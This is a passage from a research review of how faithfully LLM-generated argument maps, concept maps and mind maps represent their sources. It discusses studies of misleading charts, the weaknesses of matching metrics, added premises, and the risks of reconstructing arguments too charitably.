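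The size of the effect depends heavily on the distortion. Rho, Rau and colleagues (2024), in *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs*, had 68 undergraduates answer questions about 112 graphs. Half of the graphs contained one of 14 distortions, and the other half showed the same data without it. The odds of a correct answer were 15.4 times as high for plain line graphs as for those with uneven time intervals, 7.1 times as high as for those with an inverted axis, and only 1.4 times as high for plain bar graphs as for those with a truncated axis. If 90 percent of people read the plain graph correctly, an odds ratio of 7.1 would mean that about 56 percent read the distorted one correctly, and a ratio of 1.4 would mean that about 86 percent did.

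*Truncating the Y-Axis* (2019) reports that truncation makes differences seem bigger even to people who read the numbers correctly. Truncation looks almost harmless by Rho and colleagues' measure, but they marked answers as right or wrong, so their test would miss this effect. A diagram of an argument could mislead in the same way. A reader might correctly list every reason in it and still be wrong about which one the author cares about.

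The corrections that researchers have tried did not stop distorted charts from misleading readers. *Truncating the Y-Axis* found that marking the break in the axis does not remove the exaggeration. In *Interpretations of Data in Ethical vs. Unethical Data Visualizations*, O'Brien (2017) put an accurate paragraph next to a bar chart, a line chart and a bubble chart, and showed 256 people either distorted or undistorted versions. Those who saw the distorted charts still misread them, so a faithful summary next to an unfaithful diagram may not protect the reader. Neither study tested a general warning like Google's advice to double-check a mind map, but such a warning probably helps less than an accurate paragraph because it gives the reader less information.

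### Misleading posts with well-made charts

Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, examined 9,958 Twitter posts that used charts about COVID-19. Only 12 percent of the posts had a chart that broke a common design rule, and the rate was similar for posts with a reasoning error (11 percent) and those without one (13 percent). Many of the charts were screenshots from governments, news outlets or data websites. One post suggested that the US vaccination campaign had failed because cases were higher in August 2021 than in the summer of 2020, before the campaign began. The poster left out a sharp fall in cases earlier in 2021.

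Lisnic and colleagues found that it is hard to judge by eye whether a chart will mislead. Four annotators rated 400 posts on a scale from "not at all deceptive" to "extremely deceptive", and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.24. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to only 0.35, far below the 0.67 needed for even tentative conclusions. The annotators noticed different features of the charts, and their own views about the pandemic influenced their ratings. The researchers gave up on the ratings and looked for misreadings in the posts instead. Because they classified what posters wrote, the study doesn't show how many readers believed it.

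An evaluation that asks experts whether a generated diagram could mislead someone will probably have the same problem. Asking readers whether a diagram seems fair would be no better, because most people who saw Kong's slanted titles thought the information was neutral.

### How far this applies to argument maps

None of these experiments tested an argument map. Heiser and Tversky used diagrams of pistons and pulleys, and the others used data charts.

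The findings about titles probably apply best to argument maps. A title is a sentence, so it can steer readers towards one part of a map as easily as towards one part of a bar graph. The top box may have a similar effect, particularly if the model has reworded the author's conclusion to fit.

The findings about axes barely apply to argument maps, which have no numerical scale, but they do apply to any charts inside an infographic. Large boxes in a map are a little like large circles in a bubble chart, and readers probably take the biggest box for the main reason. A checker can compare a circle with the number it represents, but can check a box's size against the weight of a reason only if the author ranks the reasons or signals their weight in some other way.

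The findings about causation apply only partly to argument maps. Argument maps don't sort data into groups, so the result about grouping has no direct counterpart. But Xiong's participants saw causes in every format, including plain text, and readers will probably do the same with two boxes joined by an unlabelled arrow. They may also treat the box on the left as the cause, as the participants did with the variable on the horizontal axis. A researcher could easily test this by drawing the same map in both directions.

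Inverted axes are so misleading because people expect higher to mean more. Many readers don't know the conventions of argument maps, however, so they may infer too little from the arrows rather than too much, as the map readers in Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart's experiment apparently did.

### A test of what readers understood

Besides comparing graphs, an evaluation should include a comprehension test, in which people who have seen only the diagram say what the source claims, how strongly it claims it, and which reason matters most. For the school's report, the questions could be:

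- In one sentence, what does the school want to do, and why?
- What does the report say about the ban and grades? (The ban raised grades; it may have raised them; grades rose afterwards, with no cause given; nothing.)
- Which reason does the school treat as most important? (Grades; bullying; another reason; it doesn't rank them.)
- Does the report mention any objection to the ban, and if so, how does it reply?

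The open question has to come first because the later ones give away possible answers. All the questions are about what the report says, since a reader may believe that phone bans raise grades regardless of this school's findings. The diagram should stay in view, or the test will partly measure memory. At least two people should answer the questions from the source text before they see any diagram. If they disagree on a question, the test should accept both answers or drop that question.

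The control group reads the source text, and the researchers assign readers to groups at random. Suppose that 60 of 100 people who see the diagram say that the report credits the ban with the higher grades, and that 25 of 100 who read the report say the same. The diagram has then added 35 percentage points of error, with a 95 percent margin of

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{100}} \approx 0.13,$$

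or about 13 points either way. Without the control group, the diagram would get the blame for all 60 mistaken readers.

Two more groups would make the result easier to interpret. One would see a diagram drawn by a trained person, which helps separate the generated diagram's faults from the limits of diagrams in general. The other would see only the topic and guess, which shows how many answers come from what people already believed. Readers can take part in several groups if they see a different report each time, much as Xiong's participants saw each topic in a different format.

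Detecting small effects would require many readers. The test would need about 330 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 25 to 35 percent. It would make sense to test a sample of diagrams this way and check the rest by cheaper methods.

Researchers could use the same test to find which element is responsible, giving one group the original school diagram and other groups versions with a different title, a label on the arrow or equal boxes. An F1 score that ignores link labels would be the same for every version, so any difference in readers' conclusions must come from something the score leaves out.

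Having a language model answer the questions instead of people would be cheaper, but models make their own mistakes with diagrams. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub and Islam, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly reported a downward trend in a chart with an inverted axis. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may well read axes correctly. But a model that was never misled would also be a poor substitute for human readers, because the test has to find the diagrams that mislead people.

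## Concept maps and mind maps made from textbooks, articles and slides

To score a model's concept map, researchers usually write each link as a triple of concept, relation and concept, such as (road charge, reduces, traffic). They do the same for a reference map, count the triples the two maps share, and calculate precision, recall and F1. The scores depend heavily on how closely two triples must match to count as the same.

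### When two triples match

*Automated Concept Map Extraction from Text* (Galletti, Blin and Ilkou, 2025) includes a reference map about Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne in 1936 to marry Wallis Simpson. One of its triples is (edward viii, was intent on marrying, wallis simpson). If a model wrote (edward viii, wanted to marry, wallis simpson), anyone matching by meaning would accept it, but exact matching would penalise it twice, counting the model's triple as an invention and the reference triple as missing.

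ROUGE-2, a measure borrowed from research on summaries, counts the pairs of neighbouring words that two texts share. The reference triple has seven pairs and the model's has six. They share two, "edward viii" and "wallis simpson", which gives an F1 of 0.31. Both shared pairs are names, so "edward viii refused to marry wallis simpson" would also score 0.31.

Matching by meaning has the opposite weakness, since it can miss real differences. *Reducing Cognitive Load in Digital Reading* (Han, 2025) approximates it with a program that drops common words such as "of", ignores differences of up to two letters, and otherwise compares phrases by how many words they share. A triple matches only if all three parts are similar enough. Suppose late screen use "may contribute to higher rates of" insomnia in an article, but "contributes to higher rates of" insomnia in the map. The concepts match perfectly.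 The relations share three of their four remaining words, which gives 0.75, and the program adds 0.1 when phrases share several words, for a score of 0.85 (or 0.9 if it treats "may" as a common word). The triple would almost certainly pass, even though the map presents a possibility as fact.

Han included the two-letter allowance to cover plurals and spelling variants. But "increases" and "decreases" also differ by only two letters, so a map that reverses an effect can still match. A language model comparing the two triples would probably detect that mistake, but it would need instructions to count a missing "may" as an error.

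### An old benchmark and two newer methods

Galletti and colleagues trace the main benchmark for this task to Falke and Gurevych, who in 2017 used crowd workers to build concept maps for 30 groups of educational documents. Falke later added a collection called WIKI, which has 38 groups of about 15 documents and a reference map for each group. Programs of that period extracted phrases using grammar rules, merged different mentions of the same concept, ranked the results and built a small map from the highest-ranked ones. None of the earlier methods that Galletti and colleagues list reached an F1 of 20 percent on WIKI.

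That figure comes from METEOR, a measure that gives partial credit for similar wording. Each generated triple gets a score between 0 and 1 for its closest match in the reference map, and precision is the average of these scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|P_S|}\sum_{p \in P_S} \max_{r \in P_R} \text{meteor}(p, r),$$

where $P_S$ is the set of generated triples and $P_R$ the set of reference triples. Recall does the same in the other direction, starting from each reference triple.

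Galletti and colleagues tried two new methods. The first is a pipeline that has GPT-3.5 summarise each document, ranks the sentences, and uses smaller programs to find the concepts and relations in them. In the second, GPT-3.5 does everything, either from a single prompt or in steps such as summarising, extracting concepts, grouping them and choosing the most important triples.

| Method | METEOR F1 | ROUGE-2 precision | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-2 F1 |
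|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method (2017) | 19.2 | 17.0 | 10.7 | 12.9 |
| Full pipeline | 24.0 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Pipeline without ranking | 25.6 | 2.2 | 22.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5, single prompt | 21.2 | 6.3 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3.5, in steps | 28.5 | 3.9 | 24.3 | 6.0 |

The new methods score higher than the old one on METEOR but lower on ROUGE-2. Galletti and colleagues attribute this partly to paraphrasing, but length probably matters more. Dividing ROUGE-2 recall by precision roughly estimates a generated map's length relative to its reference. The ratio is about 0.6 for the 2017 method and about 6 for GPT-3.5 working in steps. METEOR barely penalizes long maps because any number of generated triples can have the same reference triple as their closest match, so a map that said in five different ways that Edward VIII abdicated could get credit for all five.

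The reference maps have faults too. Two of the ten triples in the Edward VIII map read "constitutional crisis arose wallis simpson" and "george became edward viii". The first is garbled and the second is false, so a model would lose marks for getting the history right.

GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025, and a current one would presumably score higher, but it would not solve the problem with the pipeline's summaries. The final version cut each document to 15 percent of its length before looking for relations, so any caveat missing from the summary would also be missing from the map.

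### Whole sections or single paragraphs

The scores are much higher in *Beyond Linear Digital Reading* (Han and Choi, 2025), which used GPT-4o-mini to extract concepts and relations from ten Wikipedia articles, each from a different discipline, on subjects such as tardigrades and the Mandelbrot set. The model was given each article either a section at a time or a paragraph at a time. A third version filtered the paragraph results to remove concepts that had too little to do with the surrounding section. Han's thesis describes the work more fully.

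| What the model read | Concepts: precision | Concepts: recall | Relations: precision | Relations: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections | 83.6 | 62.2 | 78.6 | 59.8 |
| Paragraphs | 57.5 | 74.5 | 52.0 | 69.1 |
| Paragraphs, then filter | 66.9 | 70.9 | 62.0 | 67.3 |

A model given only one paragraph has no context to show whether the paragraph's topic matters to the rest of the article, so it extracts more concepts and relations. Nearly half of the relations extracted this way had no match in the reference. Processing the article by section gave the best F1 for both concepts (71.2) and relations (67.7), but missed about four in ten of the reference relations.

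These figures reflect usefulness as well as faithfulness. Two annotators rated 726 concepts and 1,139 triples by how useful they would be to a student, and the reference left out only those that both rejected. An accurate triple could therefore count as wrong because it was trivial. The relation scores are surprisingly close to the concept scores, given that all three parts of a triple must match. The lenient matching rule may be part of the reason.

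Han's error analysis is more informative about caveats than the scores are. In the philosophy article, causal claims often spanned several clauses and included conditions, and the model cut them short. In the history article, 38 percent of the relation errors involved connections that the text conveyed through the order of events, pronouns or implication.

Han also had 14 students read one article with the mapping tool and another without it. They reported much less mental effort with the tool (5 versus 7.3). They answered 98 percent of the comprehension questions correctly with the tool and 97 percent without it, so the questions were too easy to show whether the maps had misled anyone.

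### What instructors and designers noticed

In *A Framework for Constructing Concept Maps from E-Books Using Large Language Models*, Ma and Chen compared GPT-4o's concepts for 12 Python lectures with the instructor's own list. The average F1 was 0.83, but precision ranged from 0.38 to 1 across lectures. The lectures mentioned some of the extra concepts only in passing, but on a map these can look as important as the main topic.

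Ma and Chen reviewed the 224 relations by hand without scoring them. They found that the 154 hierarchical relations, such as "part of", were mostly accurate, but that more of the other 70 looked plausible while explaining little. Mapping an argument requires non-hierarchical relations, such as "is evidence for" and "casts doubt on".

Zhai (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models for Knowledge Representation*, reviewed 28 studies of concept maps made with language models. The methods ranged from prompting a general model to using systems that keep a person involved throughout. Some studies validated the maps with precision, recall, F1 or semantic similarity, and some used expert reviews or learner feedback. Zhai lists validity among the unsolved problems and calls for classroom trials. Learner feedback is probably the weakest of these checks on faithfulness if the learners have seen only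 the map.

In *A Great Start, But* (He, Saravanan and colleagues, 2025), a study presented at the CHI conference, the raters saw the source itself, which was video rather than text. Each of 28 design students watched two clips of 2 minutes 20 seconds, one of a self-driving taxi and the other of a blind user's phone. For one clip they got a mind map made by a professional designer, and for the other a map that GPT-4 had made from another model's description of the footage. They rated the maps out of 100 and then edited them.

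The generated maps scored about as well as the designer's for key concepts and links, but worse for hierarchy (50.8 points against 62.1). In interviews, participants complained of redundant keywords, weak structure and missing context. They also spent longer editing the generated maps (7.4 minutes against 5.5), partly because they didn't trust the maps and went back to check the video.

The study included only four maps, two of each kind, so the results may reflect those four more than models in general. The prompt also specified "more than 20 but not less than 30 nodes and edges", which is a lot for such a short clip and may explain some of the redundant keywords.

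### Three checks on maps of lecture slides

In *Slides2MindMap*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) combine several kinds of check. They collected 12,774 slides from 24 university courses in computing and mathematics, and had lecturers and teaching assistants draw a reference mind map for each course. This took more than 200 hours.

The comparison with the reference matches concepts by name, then by abbreviation, and then by asking a language model to choose among similar candidates. It gives less credit for a concept at the wrong level. If the experts put a concept one step from the centre of a map four steps deep, and the model puts it three steps out in a map of the same depth, the match counts for

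$$1 - \left|\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}\right| = 0.5.$$

Unlike ordinary F1, this score drops when a model places a main point too low in the hierarchy, provided that the reference has the point at the right level. A link counts as correct if any path leads from the broader concept to the narrower one, so an extra heading between them isn't penalized.

A map must also have exactly one centre, no isolated concepts and no loops, and a separate score penalises features such as concepts with more than seven branches. Finally, GPT-5.4 grades the map from 1 to 5 on content accuracy, structure and usefulness for learning.

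| Method | Concept F1, adjusted for level | Link F1 | Maps that pass the basic rules | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' reference maps | – | – | 100% | 3.89 |
| AutoMindMap | 39.9 | 25.1 | 100% | 3.72 |
| One model, single prompt | 33.4 | 20.7 | 79% | 3.01 |
| PageIndex | 24.2 | 11.7 | 100% | 2.44 |

AutoMindMap, Wang and colleagues' own system, plans the main branches, adds concepts one slide deck at a time and then revises the map. The maps made with PageIndex, a document-indexing tool, all passed the basic rules, but few of their links matched the experts'.

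A link F1 of 25 is less poor than it looks, because people don't score very high either. For three courses, Wang and colleagues had new annotators draw maps without seeing the originals. The annotators' link F1 against the reference was only 54.7, compared with 33.5 for AutoMindMap on the same courses.

AutoMindMap comes much closer to the experts in the judge's ratings than in the link scores. The judge grades each map from a list of its links and a picture. Its criteria for content accuracy mostly cover concise names, sensible groupings and leaving out unimportant concepts, so a tidy map could meet them all and still misrepresent what the lecturer taught.

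### What happens when a text becomes a tree

Many mind maps are trees, in which every point except the central one has exactly one parent, so there is always one fewer link than there are points. Wang and colleagues allowed a concept to have several parents, and the experts' maps averaged 121.4 concepts and 132.9 links. A strict tree would have omitted about 12 of those links per course.

Arguments lose more than cross-links. Here is the invented passage about the road charge as a tree that a model might plausibly draw:

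- Road charge
  - Reasons to delay
    - Most commuters in one district must drive
      - Survey covered only the winter
    - Would hurt the poorest most
  - Neighbouring city
    - Traffic fell after the charge
      - Fuel prices rose that year

The map includes every claim, and none is false. But the point about fuel prices was an undercut, which a tree can't show. The map puts it under the fall in traffic, where it looks like a further detail or even another effect of the charge. The fall in traffic was itself an argument against delay, but under the heading "Neighbouring city" it is no longer shown as opposing anything.

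Letting a node have several parents wouldn't fix this. The links in Wang and colleagues' maps stand for relations such as kind, part and attribute, so an objection would still look like a subtopic.

A point that supports two others causes a different problem. If the author added that the poorest districts have the worst buses, this would help explain both why commuters must drive and why the charge would hurt the poor. The model must either put the point in one place, which weakens the other reason, or print it twice, which makes one piece of evidence look like two.

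The tree can also misrepresent how the author ranked the reasons. The author wrote "above all" about the harm to the poorest, but the tree puts it level with the survey. If the model had created a heading called "Social effects" under "Reasons to delay" and put the harm to the poorest there, the main reason would have dropped below the survey. Models often add such headings to keep branches tidy, and readers may well take a point's distance from the centre as a sign of its importance. If a text treats its reasons as equals, placing them at different levels suggests a ranking that the author never made.

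Caveats tend to end up at the outer edge of a map because each one is attached to the claim it limits. In a mind map with collapsible branches, like those in Gemini Notebook, a reader may never open the branch containing a caveat, such as that a survey covered only the winter. Generated maps are also least complete at their outer levels. AutoMindMap found 72 percent of the experts' concepts one step from the centre, but only 40 percent of those four or more steps out.

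## An argument-mapping system that passes one test and fails another

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a text into an argument map in up to twelve steps, mostly by prompting a language model. Annotators gave its maps of short textbook arguments nearly full marks. But when the researchers scored its maps of student essays by exact match, the F1 for links was 0.41 out of 100.

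### From text to map

One of their examples is about a college teacher. It runs roughly like this:

> The teacher will have to pass everyone, because students who fail will leave and the board doesn't want to lose their fees. It could be different if the college put academic merit first. But it clearly doesn't, since the director told a meeting that balancing the books is the absolute priority this semester.

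In slightly shortened form, the system's map contains these statements:

1. The teacher must pass all students.
2. Students who fail would drop out.
3. The board does not want to lose their fees.
4. If merit came first, the situation would be different.
5. Merit does not come first at this college.
6. The director said that financial balance is the absolute priority.
7. If the board doesn't want to lose the fees, it will act to stop students failing, for example by pressuring staff.
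8. The teacher has to follow the board and so will pass students if the board demands it.

The first six come from the text, and the model added the last two.

The system first picks out the statements that contribute to the argument and discards the rest. If the model misclassifies a caveat as background, the caveat is discarded too, and no later step checks for the omission.

The next step merges statements that repeat each other or belong to the same line of reasoning. If the model had merged the two statements about merit, readers couldn't have seen that the director's remark supports only the second. Putting several statements in one box can also hide an objection. In the map of an argument about escaped thieves, one box holds both the objection that a guard may have been asleep and the reply that this is unlikely.

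The system then rewrites each statement so that it makes sense by itself, for instance by replacing pronouns. In the teacher's map, "could be different" has become "would be", which removes a hedge. The map also corrects what must be a slip in the English text, which says that failing would lead to students "failing to drop out", whereas the map has them dropping out. The correction is surely right, but the map marks neither change.

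Next, the model chooses the main conclusion. The rest of the map is arranged under it, so a wrong choice can present a reason as the text's main point. The system can't handle a conclusion that the author leaves unstated. The passage about the teacher could be a complaint that the college cares only about money, but the system couldn't put that complaint at the top of a map.

The system works backwards from the conclusion. It looks for statements that support or attack the conclusion, then for statements that support or attack each of those, and so on. To prevent loops, it considers only statements it hasn't visited yet, so the order in which it processes statements can affect the map. The director's remark is evidence that merit doesn't come first, but it also helps explain why the board wants the fees. Once the system has attached the remark to one of these claims, it may not be able to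 attach it to the other.

A further step finds a place for any statements that are still unattached. This prevents omissions but encourages the model to invent links that the author may never have made. Lenz and Bergmann's *ArgueMapper Assistant* describes a program that suggests parts of a map for people to correct. The program's prompt similarly forbids unattached statements, and it discourages maps in which every reason connects directly to the main claim. Lenz and Bergmann report that the program's maps sometimes have more levels than people would give them, and the prompt is probably part of the reason.

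The system also marks whether reasons work jointly or separately. The teacher's first two reasons work only as a pair, since students dropping out would put no pressure on the teacher if the board didn't care about fees. If the map showed them as separate reasons, a reader who rejected one would think the other still supported the conclusion. The terms for this distinction are easy to mix up, and Pirozelli and colleagues use "convergent" for separate reasons in their main text but for joint ones in the caption under the teacher's map.

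The map also adds unstated premises. One is that the board puts pressure on staff, a fairly serious accusation that the text never makes. The map distinguishes added premises from the author's own only by colour, grey for added and black for the author's, so the distinction is lost as soon as someone copies out the statements.

The model then classifies each attack as a rebuttal, which denies a claim, or an undercut. The remark about merit describes a case in which the board's wish for fees might not settle the matter, but the author immediately says the case doesn't apply. A map that showed the remark as a rebuttal would make it look like a reason why the teacher need not pass everyone.

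Before drawing the diagram, the system removes links it treats as redundant. If the director's remark supports the claim about fees, and that claim supports the conclusion, the system deletes any direct arrow from the remark to the conclusion. But the author may have meant the remark as a separate reason, because a teacher might obey a director without thinking about fees. As Pirozelli and colleagues describe it, the rule also requires only that a longer path exist, regardless of whether its links support or attack.

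### Nearly full marks on textbook arguments

Pirozelli and colleagues first tested their system on 42 arguments from an argumentation textbook by Marcus Sacrini, who had also drawn the reference diagrams. The arguments average about 330 characters, which is shorter than the one about the teacher. Two annotators rated each map from 1 to 3, using the source text and the reference diagram, and they knew that other readings could be correct. The maps averaged 2.96 for completeness and 2.92 for faithfulness. Across the 84 faithfulness ratings, the annotators took off only about seven points in total.

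On this scale, only fully faithful maps get a 3, and maps with minor additions get a 2. Since the system routinely adds premises, the annotators evidently didn't count most of these as additions, perhaps because they rated added premises separately (2.86). The average for undercuts was 2.90, but only eight arguments had any, and annotators were to give a 3 where none was needed. If all the other maps got a 3, the eight averaged about 2.5.

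A stricter check of the same maps gave lower scores. One annotator compared their boxes with those in the reference diagrams and found a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 73 percent. More than a quarter of the reference boxes therefore had no match, although the other annotators considered the maps almost perfectly complete. Pirozelli and colleagues explain that the system often kept in one box what the reference split into two, which trained people also do. The links were right 81 percent of the time, but this figure excludes objections, added premises and any argument with fewer than two matching boxes.

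Even the stricter check ignored changes in tense and modal verbs, on the grounds that these don't affect the argument, so the change from "could" to "would" did not count against the teacher's map.

### Why the essay score is so low

The second evaluation used the student essays that Stab and Gurevych's annotators had mapped, along with abstracts of medical trials. A box counted as correct only if it covered exactly the same stretch of text as a box in the reference. For comparison, Pirozelli and colleagues give the scores of a specialised model that Morio and colleagues published in 2022.

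| Texts | Method | Boxes, F1 | Links, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | The system | 33.03 | 0.41 |
| Student essays | The system, given the correct boxes | – | 22.88 |
| Student essays | Specialised model | 85.20 | 55.72 |
| Medical abstracts | The system | 59.65 | 20.82 |
| Medical abstracts | The system, given the correct boxes | – | 51.51 |
| Medical abstracts | Specialised model | 70.93 | 39.74 |

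Pirozelli and colleagues point out that their system beats the specialised model by almost 12 points on links in the medical abstracts. But their system was given the correct boxes, while the specialised model had to find its own.

Exact matching accounts for most of the drop from 22.88 to 0.41, because a link can match only if the boxes at both ends do. If a third of the boxes match, roughly a ninth of the links still have a chance. Suppose the system gets those links right as often as it does with the correct boxes. Then the expected score is

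$$0.33^2 \times 22.88 \approx 2.5.$$

The real link score is much lower still, and matches what a box score of about 13 would produce. The main results give a box score of 33.03, but an appendix to the paper puts exact matches on the essays close to zero, which is inconsistent with that figure. Whichever is right, most of the boxes were nearly correct, because the box score for the essays rose to about 82 when the researchers lowered the required similarity, measured by overlapping characters, to 0.6. By the same rough calculation, this would raise the link score to about 15.

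A score of 22.88 with the correct boxes is still poor, since a second trained person would probably score between 60 and 80 on many of these links. The essays' length is a likely reason, because the system did much better on the shorter medical abstracts, and the people who tested ArgueMapper Assistant also found its suggested links less helpful in long texts. But essays and abstracts differ in more than length, so we can't attribute the whole 29-point gap to length.

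The researchers also switched off the optional steps for this test so that the output would resemble the reference maps. It isn't clear exactly which steps they disabled, because the paper marks eight as optional but lists only four as disabled, and the system can't work without three of those four. If the researchers did disable the optional steps, more boxes could match exactly because the system wouldn't rewrite them, but more links would be missing because it wouldn't place leftover statements. No experiment measures either effect.

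This also means the two evaluations tested different systems. The essay scores don't cover rewriting or adding premises, the steps most likely to make a map unfaithful.

It is harder to tell how much lenient grading contributed, because the annotators didn't rate the essay maps on their three-point scale. The closest thing to such a test is a master's thesis, *A Web Application for Generating Argument Maps for Essays Using LLMs*, in which Chalmers (2025) read generated maps alongside student essays and found that the maps represented the essays accurately. A different system made those maps, so they don't show that the ones scoring 0.41 were good, but a map with a very low exact-match score could well look fine to a reader.

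Asking people to correct a map may test it better than asking them to grade it, because they have to find specific mistakes. Lenz and Bergmann tested their assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, by having three computer science students each map 15 news articles by hand and then another 15 with its help. The students then corrected each other's maps. They found 0.79 errors per 1,000 characters in the maps made by hand and 0.90 in the assisted ones, even though a student had already reviewed the model's suggestions. Most of the errors were missing statements and links of the wrong type. People rarely disagree about whether a link is a support or an attack, so the errors in link type are probably real.

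The assistant cut the time per 1,000 characters from five minutes to four. Practice may explain some of the saving, because all three students worked by hand first. Two of the three rated the suggested links as not reliable, but all three wanted to keep using the tool.

### Different maps from the same text

Pirozelli and colleagues made one map of each text with each of three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Each score therefore reflects a single run. They note that the structure varied considerably between runs, so another run of the same system might produce a better or worse map. They also don't say which model's maps the scores are for.

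They suggest generating several maps and choosing the most coherent. This puts faithfulness at risk, because the most coherent map of a muddled text may be one where the model has tidied up the reasoning. The students who used ArgueMapper Assistant also got different maps from the same article and were sometimes unsure which to keep.

Running the system several times can still help a checker decide where to look. A link that appears in only one of five maps is worth comparing with the text. But appearing in all five doesn't show that a link is correct, since a model can misread a sentence the same way each time.

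### Premises the author left out

Added premises can make up a large part of a map. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns an argument into a list of premises and a conclusion, and ran it on 3,175 arguments. On average, 41 percent of the premises in a list were implicit, meaning the author had never stated them.

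Some additions are harmless or useful, but others are clutter. In the map about the thieves, the system added five premises, four of which are slightly different versions of the claim that a good guard would have been awake and seen them. The author had said only that the guard was very unlikely to be asleep, but one of the added premises is that a good guard would not have been asleep.

A model can also find a premise to justify almost any link. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, asked the language model DeepSeek v3.2 for two chains of reasoning from the same starting point, one leading to a given claim and the other away from it. In one example, a spider's web is torn. The premise that torn webs come from trapped prey escaping supports the claim that a large insect recently got away, while the premise that the wind tore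 the web gives no reason to believe it. Either premise would look reasonable in a grey box, and a reader of the finished map would see only the one the model picked.

Feng and Hunter then had a program translate the statements into formal logic and check whether the claim followed. On one dataset of arguments, the program confirmed 29 percent of the supporting links when it used the premise the dataset marks as correct, and 56 percent when it used a three-step chain from the model. The longer chains make the claim easier to prove, but they aren't necessarily closer to what the author meant.

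A second paper by Feng and Hunter, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), shows the danger more clearly. They used Peldszus and Stede's short texts and told the model in advance whether each link was support or attack. One writer had argued that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. Asked for a single premise, the model supplied a modest one, that odour is a negative environmental impact. Asked for six steps, it turned the complaint about smell into a claim about public health, arguing that the smell indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases that pollute the air and damage people's health.

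The logic program again did better with more steps, classifying 43 percent of the pairs correctly without added premises and about 56 percent with four steps. Guessing would give 33 percent. Since the model already had the right answer when it wrote the premises, part of the gain may come from the model writing that answer into them.

### When charity makes a map less faithful

Philosophers usually teach students to reconstruct arguments charitably, by choosing the most reasonable interpretation of what someone wrote. This guards against the straw man, a distorted version of an argument that is easier to attack. Aikin and Casey (2016) argue in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* that people can also make the opposite mistake and build an "iron man" by inappropriately making an opponent's argument stronger than it is.

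One argument in Ryu and Chu's collection, written by a model instructed to include a fallacy, shows how a map could do this. Its first premise is that if there were no objective moral absolutes, cultures would disagree about morality. Its second is that cultures do disagree, and it concludes that there are no absolutes. The conclusion doesn't follow, since absolutes could exist and some cultures could be wrong about them. A charitable mapper might reverse the first premise to "if cultures disagree, there are no absolutes." That would make the argument valid, but it would no longer be the argument the author made, and readers of the map couldn't see the author's mistake.

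Reading an argument charitably makes sense for someone who wants to know whether its conclusion is true, because a bad argument proves little either way, but it is a poor rule for someone checking how well a report supports its recommendation. Mappers do need a little charity, or they would reproduce wording slips such as the teacher's students "failing to drop out". A reasonable compromise is to correct slips of wording, mark the corrections, and leave the reasoning unchanged.

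The test that Ryu and colleagues use for their 2026 program follows a similar principle. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sees the source argument and two reconstructions of it. It decides which is better on each of three criteria:

- Accuracy: the reconstruction represents the author's actual reasoning, including any gaps and fallacies.
- Completeness: it contains all the essential premises.
- Parsimony: it contains no unnecessary ones. A premise that only spells out what the author clearly implied is allowed, but one that repairs a fallacy counts against the reconstruction.

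The judge then names an overall winner or declares a tie. Its instructions forbid rewarding a reconstruction for fixing the author's logic. A human expert checked a sample of the judge's decisions and agreed with 89.5 percent of them. This is good enough for comparing two methods over many arguments, but about one in ten verdicts on individual maps would be wrong.

The results suggest that forcing arguments into valid form makes the reconstructions less faithful. The 2026 program checks for fallacies before it reconstructs an argument, so that it can keep them in the reconstruction. Ryu and colleagues compared it with a version that lacked this step. Excluding ties, the full program won 74 percent of the comparisons for arguments with errors in their logical form, 67 percent for arguments with other fallacies, and 56 percent for arguments with none.

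Validity was also a poor guide to faithfulness. The program's reconstructions were always valid, while those from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using a single prompt and its highest reasoning setting, were valid only 81 percent of the time. Yet GPT-5.2 won 49 percent of the comparisons against the program, again excluding ties. Anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true as well.

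An earlier program from some of the same researchers also did well on one test and badly on another. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used it on criticisms from peer reviews of AI papers, and human annotators rated its reconstructions 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness on average. In the 2026 comparison it won only 21.4 percent of the time against its successor, although all of its reconstructions were valid. These results are compatible because the texts were different, the underlying model had changed, and a decent reconstruction can lose to a better one. Conversely, a map can win a pairwise test even when both maps are unfaithful.

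Deliberately contradictory texts are a good test of whether a system repairs arguments, because a faithful map has to show the contradiction. Chalmers tried some, and they made the model invent content.

Checks inside a program can miss such problems too. Ryu and colleagues show how their program handles an argument that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The argument's author adds that with the morning-after pill "the analogy is even closer". In the first draft, the program added a general principle covering any two practices with this effect. Its internal judge, which is instructed to be charitable, unlike the pairwise test, flagged that the principle would also cover celibacy, and the program narrowed it. But the program had also deleted the morning-after pill, because the logical proof didn't need it. The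 final version still omitted the pill, the author's closest analogy, and the internal judge passed it as complete.

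## Causal diagrams drawn from research papers and interviews

A supporting link in an argument map records a reason that someone gave, but a causal link reads like a fact about the world, so people may act on it. If a model invents an arrow from "longer opening hours" to "fewer missed appointments", a clinic manager may extend the opening hours. How often models invent such arrows seems to depend a lot on the source text.

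### Texts made of nonsense words

The easiest texts to diagram state one cause and one effect in every sentence. For *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025), Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues wrote 24 such texts to test sd-ai, their open-source program for drawing causal maps with a language model. "SD" stands for system dynamics, a field that uses causal loop diagrams to plan computer simulations.

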